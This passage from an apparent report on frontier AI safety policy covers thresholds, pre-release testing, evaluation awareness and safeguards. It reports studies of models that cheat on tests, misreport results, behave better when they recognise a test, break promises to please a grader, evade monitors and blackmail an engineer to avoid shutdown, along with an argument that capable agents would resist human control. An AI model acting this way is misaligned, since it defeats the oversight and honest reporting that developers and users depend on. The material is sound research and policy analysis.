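Anthropic made the largest retreat. Under its original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 version promises a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model that can automate AI research, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. It can still pause voluntarily, and says it would strongly consider doing so in other cases.

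The same rewrite introduced regular public reports on the risks of its models, now due every three to six months. In April the company gave the Trust power to demand outside review of these reports. A year earlier, in May 2025, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that other routes to misuse were more likely.

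OpenAI's 2025 revision made AI self-improvement a category of its own and removed persuasion from the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that no response by society could cope with the most extreme persuasive ability described in the first version. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. In April 2026 it also raised its recommended security for weapons, cyber and manipulation, and added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

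### OpenAI reaches a Critical threshold

These policies faced their most demanding test so far in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models, during a test, compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

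By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The company restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, judged the remaining risk low enough, and released Astra on 3 September.

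The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of the project and hold back one large training run until 28 August. But the 2025 framework had left the Critical standard unwritten, so the company worked out the protections and judged them sufficient within four weeks. The framework doesn't specify whether refusing 91.5% of requests is enough, or how much the other layers of protection must catch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized the sections on safeguards in 2025 for saying little about how sure the company had to be. The evidence at release was also mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra better aligned than its predecessor, but reported that it could sometimes evade monitors in tests that instructed it to.

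### Compute thresholds

Capability thresholds can only be applied once there is a model to test. Lawmakers also wanted to identify early which models deserve attention, so they used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, which developers can estimate in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold.

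A common estimate multiplies 6 by the number of parameters (the model's weights) and by the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

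This model is above the EU's threshold but below California's threshold of 10²⁶, which it would reach if trained on about 42 trillion tokens. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only that part counts toward the estimate. If this model used 40 billion parameters per token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds, although its developer would still have to store and protect all 400 billion.

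Compute is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training, so a model might become dangerous well below a compute threshold that lawmakers set for older methods. Compute is better suited to deciding which developers must run tests than to interpreting the results.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the expected harm, for example to a certain number of deaths a year. Estimating that harm means multiplying several guesses. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose 100 people a year are capable of attempting a certain attack, a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The expected number of extra deaths is:

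100 × (0.002 − 0.001) × 100,000 = 10,000 a year

That average stands for one extra successful attack every ten years, so several quiet years would not show that the estimate was wrong.

| Changed guess | Expected extra deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 10 attackers instead of 100 | 1,000 |
| Success rises only to 0.11% | 1,000 |
| Success rises to 1.1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 deaths per success | 100 |
| The model also attracts 50 more attackers | 20,000 |

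If the estimates of the number of attackers, the rise in their success and the death toll are all ten times too high or all ten times too low, the true total is 10 or 10 million respectively. Nobody has good data on any of the three, which is a strong reason not to base a release decision on a single total.

The calculation is still useful because it can include safeguards. If safeguards blocked 90% of the extra successes, the original estimate would drop to 1,000, but the model's ability would stay the same, and so would its position relative to a capability threshold. A company using the calculation must also state how much risk it would accept. Google DeepMind asks only for an "acceptable level" of remaining risk, and OpenAI asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it.

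### How thresholds fail

Vague wording lets two honest assessors disagree about the same model. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its new policy that month referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. When readers asked whether that meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, Anthropic chose the pace of progress. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace level. Under that reading, AI could take over much of the research without triggering the pace test, although the separate test for replacing all research staff would still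 apply.

OpenAI's measure of research speed could trigger action too late. It requires a model generation's progress in about four weeks, sustained for several months. By the time the company could confirm this, it might have trained several more generations.

Companies may also change a threshold when a model gets close to it. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. Google DeepMind's policy lets the company adjust an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the model is still far from the main threshold. Some alert thresholds are too sensitive, but a company that rewrites a threshold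 at that point knows which of its models the new wording will cover. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask how it would judge the model under the old wording too.

Rivals' releases can be another reason to lower protections. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires its board and the Trust to approve any decision that depends heavily on a comparison with rivals. Google DeepMind treats rivals' models as an ordinary factor when it assesses misuse.

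The invented estimate shows the problem with this reasoning. If one company's unprotected model has already raised attackers' success rate to 0.2%, a second model that offers the same help barely raises it further. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing only its own model would save almost nobody, yet withdrawing both would save 10,000 expected lives a year.

### Why developers want flexibility

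Anthropic cites this problem as its main reason for abandoning the unconditional pause. If careful developers stop alone, the least careful set the pace of development, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Google DeepMind likewise argues that its security recommendations have limited value unless the whole field adopts them.

Developers also have practical reasons to keep their policies flexible. Anthropic's early policy required tests every three months, which took up time that staff could have spent improving the tests. In 2024, the company found that it had finished one round three days late because its teams were refining their methods. It extended the interval to six months and stopped specifying the tests in advance, since predefined tests may miss new dangers or raise needless alarms. It later also stopped listing exact controls for future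 models because it found such lists too rigid.

These are good reasons to let tests and tools change, but weaker reasons to leave the acceptable level of risk undefined, because a company could keep that limit fixed while improving how it measures risk. Anthropic believes outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

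## Testing a model before it is used

A capability threshold has no effect until someone measures a model against it, so developers test frontier models before release and publish the results in a document called a system card. Capability tests measure the most a model can do. Behaviour tests measure how it tends to act when it could act well or badly. Safeguard tests check whether the protections around it hold when people try to get past them.

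A good result on one kind of test doesn't carry over to another. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that the company offers under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while Mythos has looser ones and goes to organisations that apply for access. Capability test results therefore apply to both, but a test of Fable's safeguards reveals little about Mythos.

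### What a model can do at its best

When a model refuses a task, capability testers can't tell whether it could have done it, so they want a version that rarely refuses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a simulated covert influence campaign in which the company tested a variant with reduced safety training. OpenAI gave the biosecurity group SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

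Testers also give the model software tools, take the developer's advice on how to get the best from it, and let it try more than once. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. The 88% figure matters for an attacker who can check each answer easily, but 10% is more realistic if every wrong answer takes a month of laboratory work.

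GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers difficult practical laboratory problems, compared with a baseline of 21.6% for human experts. That was about three percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in capability.

#### Biology with and without AI

Most biology thresholds concern how much a model helps people, which an exam score can't show. A human uplift study measures this directly by giving some participants the model and others only the tools they would have had anyway.

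*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public study of this kind in a physical laboratory, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were taught nothing beyond safety training and a short course on using AI, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples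 did not know which group had produced them.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so on that evidence alone AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a gap that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

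This result doesn't prove that AI gives novices no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling in the odds of success. Participants also didn't have to buy equipment or join the steps into one project, which would have made the work harder for both groups. The models tested are now more than a year old.

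*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported a much larger effect for work done entirely on computers. Across eight sets of tasks that took up to 13 hours, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with the novices, so the novices were not using them to their full ability.

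The two results are compatible. A model can supply knowledge, but somebody still has to keep a cell culture free of contamination, and both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource. The computer results are alarming if a lack of knowledge is what stops attackers. If a lack of practical skill stops them instead, the laboratory trial is better evidence, although it is too small to be reassuring.

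Anthropic ran a different exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 to test how much the model helps experts. Teams had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, involving either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Of 32 participants, 27 said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons.

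Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it. The days saved are also estimates by graders, who had to imagine the work without AI. A control group would make the comparison more reliable, but such specialists are scarce and expensive.

OpenAI has been trying tests that go beyond questions with known answers. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have read the answers during training. This is a small sample, and OpenAI describes the test as exploratory. In another test, the model runs part of a simulated laboratory and modifies the DNA of three harmless organisms.

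#### Cyber and AI research

Cyber tests are easier to grade because software can check the outcome. In *Cybench* (2024), Andy Zhang, Neil Perry and colleagues took 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions. A model working as an agent had to find a weakness in a practice system and recover a hidden piece of text, and it passed if the text was right. The best model at the time solved 7 of the 40 tasks without hints. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team in the competition more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken almost 25 hours.

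Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on another cyber test, ExploitBench. A perfect score can help show that a model has crossed a threshold, but the test can no longer measure how far past it the next model is. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI places the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at its Critical level for cyber and at High for biology and AI self-improvement. Anthropic faced a similar difficulty with Opus 5.5, which equalled or beat two earlier Claude models on every cyber test in its card. The company had to judge from other evidence whether the model could develop new kinds of attack, and it saw no sign that it could.

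AI research is harder to test because the threshold concerns the pace of work across a whole company. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, and the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. Because the estimate is so close to the threshold, the decision depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof.

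### How a model tends to behave

In a behaviour test, testers give a model the chance to do something wrong and count how often it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model deceives a user when its search tool is broken, and whether it exploits a honeypot, a deliberate trap, while working on a difficult hacking problem. Testers usually compare the rate with an earlier model's. There is rarely a fixed pass mark, so a company can report that a model has improved without saying what rate would have stopped the release.

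Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI amended it to clarify which of these tests it had built after training. The distinction matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still behave badly in unfamiliar situations.

It can also be hard to tell whether a test was graded correctly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 through a set of traps and found that it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Some of the runs marked as cheating initially looked like errors by the automatic grader, but closer inspection showed that Fable had misreported numbers in its own solutions.

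#### Right behaviour for the wrong reason

Even a correctly graded test does not show why the model behaved well. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

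Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one training run that included no safety training. They made copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and office memos, which described what different parties preferred. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy got the same story with the preferences swapped. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

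gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't) − (rate when the preferences are reversed)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers used documents rather than prompt instructions because a capable model may recognise such instructions as a test and answer accordingly.

They first tried the method on copies of another model, each of which they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right party. It did less well with the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four test sets.

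For each stage of o3, they then trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three harmless choices of coding style, six pairs of parties and both directions. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Results for conflicts between the other parties changed little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything they read.

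The researchers also tested honesty, using the earliest and latest versions of the model. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. In the documents, either the grader wanted the task done at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The latest version broke its promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly wanted the task done and 9% when the grader supposedly wanted honesty, compared with 40% and 24% for the earliest version. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about 68 times as high in the first case as in the second for the latest version, and about twice as high for the earliest.

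A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The increase was less consistent elsewhere, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions had just learned the documents better, and concluded that this did not adequately explain the change. They studied one training run without safety training, so their result doesn't give a rate for the o3 that the public used. But it shows that a model can pass an honesty test because it expects honesty to score well.

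### When a model recognises the test

Behaviour tests are meant to predict what a model will do in real use. They can't do this reliably if the model behaves differently when it treats a situation as a test.

The effect can be large. In one trap, peralice found that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A tester who had seen only the labelled runs would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate of cheating almost fivefold. The experiment covered a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

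Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognizes a test, both in its internal activity and in what it writes. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and an AI judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that treating the situation as a test appears to have shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

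The 43% does not mean that 43% of the good results are false, because a model may behave well whether or not it suspects a test. It may even behave worse when it suspects one, because it treats the consequences as imaginary. cheema objects that Anthropic's card gives little indication of whether recognising a test makes behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't correct the other figures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that recognition might be more common than the company believed.

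More realistic tests help. OpenAI forecast GPT-6 Astra's bad behaviour partly by simulating the work its staff give its coding agent. But realism has a limit, because some of the most important behaviour would occur in situations that have never arisen, which testers have to invent.

### Whether the safeguards hold

Safeguard testers turn the protections back on and try to get past them as an attacker would. They send harmful requests, directly and over long conversations, and count how many the model refuses or its filters block. They also send harmless requests that look similar, because a filter that blocked all of biology would stop every harmful biology request but also the legitimate ones. They compare the results with those of the previous model, or of the same model with some protections off.

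SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows why testers examine each layer of protection separately. The model itself can refuse a request, and filters called classifiers can block a request or an answer. One test used requests for help getting past the checks that companies make on orders for synthetic DNA. With all safeguards on, the system refused every request. When OpenAI turned off the biology classifiers, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused them all. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued to help, but SecureBio warned that the same help could still be applied to a dangerous sequence.

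If the testers had checked only the complete system, they would have seen a perfect score and missed the fault. The model's own refusals matter because attackers sometimes defeat classifiers, and because developers turn classifiers off for trusted customers. Suppose the classifiers miss 1 harmful request in 100, an invented figure. Of 10,000 such requests, the early model would have helped with about 98. A model that refused 99% by itself would have helped with 1, provided the two layers fail independently. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, four days after it gained access, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

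Passing is a matter of degree here too, and stricter safeguards can block more harmless requests. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (an especially serious way past the safeguards) for Opus 5.5. It still temporarily blocked a wider range of cyber requests while it worked to make its classifiers stop fewer harmless ones. In tests without those extra protections, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, and refused malicious requests least often.

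### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model goes through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If a model completes about 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials. At a rate of 0.1%, the model would still fail 10,000 times in 10 million uses.

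| Test result | Highest likely failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 trials | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| One failure in 3,000 trials | 0.16% | 16,000 |
| No failures in 100 trials | 3% | 300,000 |
| No failures in 30 million trials | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the real number of failures could be zero. Ten thousand failures might be acceptable if they are a chatbot's clumsy answers, but not if they come from agents that can delete a company's records.

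The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. If testers write 30 versions of each of 100 scenarios, they have 3,000 trials. But if the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, those trials provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3%.

Trials must also resemble real use. If a model recognised 43% of the 3,000 trials as tests and behaved well in those only for that reason, 1,710 useful trials would remain and the limit would rise to about 0.18%. The real risk could be far higher if the model recognised exactly the scenarios in which it would otherwise have done most harm. Trials resemble real use least when the users are attackers, who look for the one request in a million that works and then send it repeatedly, so a low average failure rate is weak evidence that a model will resist misuse.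 OpenAI similarly cautioned in its card for GPT-6 Astra that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Agents that may be impossible to test

More trials would solve some of these problems. But in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argued that more trials would not solve them for long-term planning agents. These agents choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. The researchers were especially concerned with agents trained with reinforcement learning to maximise reward.

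Cohen and colleagues argue that if people can withhold reward from an agent that seeks it, the agent can expect more reward by stopping them from interfering, provided it is capable enough to succeed. A capable agent may also be able to tell whether it has a real opportunity to do so. If testers give it no real opportunity, the test is uninformative, because a dangerous agent has every reason to behave like a safe one. Giving it a real opportunity makes the test informative, but an agent that fails may escape human control. They conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

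How much testers can learn from a pass depends on how often a dangerous agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous, and that a safe agent always passes. If a dangerous agent would pass 99% of the time, a pass lowers their estimate only to 9.9%. If it recognised just half of all tests and misbehaved in the rest, five passes in a row would lower the estimate to about 0.35%. This second figure assumes that the tests are independent and that the agent misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test. But an agent that plans far ahead does best by behaving well whenever it is in doubt, if the consequences of being caught would be bad enough for it.

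The premise about reward is more open to dispute. Training an agent with reward does not guarantee that reward becomes its goal, and Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward. They also treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation. Their results give the premise some support because the tendency grew during training, but preferring the grader's coding style is very different from planning to seize control of the grader.

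Supporters of testing can also reply that testers have more than two options. Testers can change what a model expects the grader to reward, as in the o3 experiment, or read the model's internal activity. Both methods let them look for the reasons behind good behaviour without giving the model a real chance to escape. But the methods work only if the agent can't defeat them, and researchers have checked them only on models much weaker than the agents Cohen and colleagues had in mind. Testing weaker agents first and extrapolating has the same weakness, because the dangerous incentive takes effect only when the agent is capable enough to succeed.

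Another answer is to give the model a real opportunity to misbehave inside a sealed environment, where failure would do no harm. This works only if the environment stays sealed, and some of the serious incidents of 2026 began in test environments, including the one in which OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face. The argument applies least to today's models, which still fail tests often enough for testers to learn from them. It grows stronger as failures become rarer, because testers can't tell from the results alone whether a model has become safer or better at recognising tests.

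## Restricting who may use a model and what it may do

When tests show that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, its developer can still release it with several layers of protection. Some change the model, while others stand between it and the people who want to use it. Each stops a different kind of misuse and puts a different burden on honest users.

### Training a model to refuse and to accept correction

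Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on example conversations in which an assistant declines such requests and helps with harmless ones. They then use reinforcement learning to make good answers more likely. They use the same methods to train a model to accept correction, which means letting people overrule it, retrain it or shut it down.

Refusal training stops people who simply ask for something dangerous. It also hinders honest users whenever the model refuses a harmless request, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025. A failure is obvious in a single conversation but hard to predict, because the training examples cover only a small sample of the requests the model will receive.

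Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated one such failure at Anthropic. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without software tools. The researchers concluded that in unfamiliar situations the models relied on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved machines.

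The researchers then tried different training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of scenarios like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| A similar amount, in which the assistant also explains its values | About 3% |
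| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. After the advice training, a model facing replacement wrote, "I'm being decommissioned through a legitimate company process," and chose to comply.

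Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but did not reduce bad behaviour in separate audits, where training on the advice data worked best. A developer who trains on its own test may lose a warning sign without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI characters cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

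Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on small and medium-sized models, and they do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward. In December Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, gave a more pessimistic general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are consistent, since the more obvious data that Kutasov and colleagues tried had failed before they found data that worked broadly.

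In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training against ten known problems, including deception. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems already had public tests, and researchers can use this approach only against failures that someone has already described.

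### Filters on requests and answers

Because a model trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes complies with them, developers add classifiers to check requests and answers. When a classifier flags an exchange, the system can block it or pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic chose the second method for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that some high-risk cyber and biology requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8.

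Filters hindered legitimate users most in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. In August Anthropic retrained the filter on more detailed rules, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. People can now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results, but the filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists cannot use the model for much of their work. A cautious filter would probably have stopped the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, because they isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

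Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 million conversations include 10 real attempts at misuse, and that a filter catches 95% of real attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real attempts caught

Only about one alarm in 106 is for a real attack. Flagging fewer innocent conversations raises that proportion a great deal, while catching more attacks barely changes it.

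| Real attempts caught | Innocent conversations flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% |

The right setting depends on what happens after an alarm. If a false alarm only gives someone a weaker model's answer, a developer can tolerate thousands of them. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* put the rate for Fable 5 at under 5% of sessions at launch. With the filter that had 1,000 false alarms, closing an account after every alarm would punish about 105 innocent people for each guilty one. Having staff check every alarm for ten minutes would take about 170 hours, roughly a month's work for one person.

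Developers hear far more about filters that are too strict than about filters that are too weak, because users complain about false alarms but usually no one reports a missed attack. Anthropic therefore pays outsiders who report ways past its safeguards. By May 2025 they had found one method that worked generally, and the company had fixed the flaw, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

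Users also need to know when a filter has acted, because a researcher who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer may draw a false conclusion from it. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Fable and Mythos that the system would make its help with frontier AI development less effective without telling the user. After an outcry described by Willison (2026), Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible.

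### Watching accounts over time

A filter that examines one conversation at a time can miss a project spread over many. Developers therefore look for patterns across an account's history, and Anthropic removes users who keep trying to get around its protections. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it also pays other firms to search public forums and black markets for stolen login details.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The scientists had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* noted that a single biology request can look legitimate. Monitoring found the pattern only after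 Claude had answered some of the questions.

Monitoring reduces legitimate users' privacy. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company normally keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days. This is a problem for a hospital or law firm that has promised its clients not to leave their data with anyone else. Anthropic plans to let such customers store the records themselves while automated monitoring continues. Monitoring can also miss misuse, so if a developer closes few accounts, misuse may be rare or the monitoring may be poor.

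### Identity checks and trusted access

Checking users' identities can distinguish a virologist from a weapon builder who sends the same request. Trusted-access schemes loosen the filters for people who pass such a check, so honest specialists can do some of the work that the filters had blocked.

Anthropic's scheme for computer security has had three levels since October 2026, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

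| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No standard limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
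| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An individual must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A team that wants Red Team access must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls its own devices, and provide evidence of its testing work. Some activities are forbidden at every level, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

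In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton compared these checks to the rules that make banks verify their customers. He pointed out that banks became liable for what malicious customers did with their money and could not plead wilful ignorance. AI developers may want similar evidence that they took care. But a bank's checks do not stop an honest customer who later turns to crime, or a thief who takes over an honest customer's account. In a trusted-access scheme, either of them also gets weaker filters. Anthropic therefore requires data retention for most members and makes them replace access keys at least every seven days.

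The restrictions are hardest on people without an institution behind them. An independent researcher can get only Defense access. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been in business for at least a year, have two certified testers and provide proof of recent work. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Axios observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

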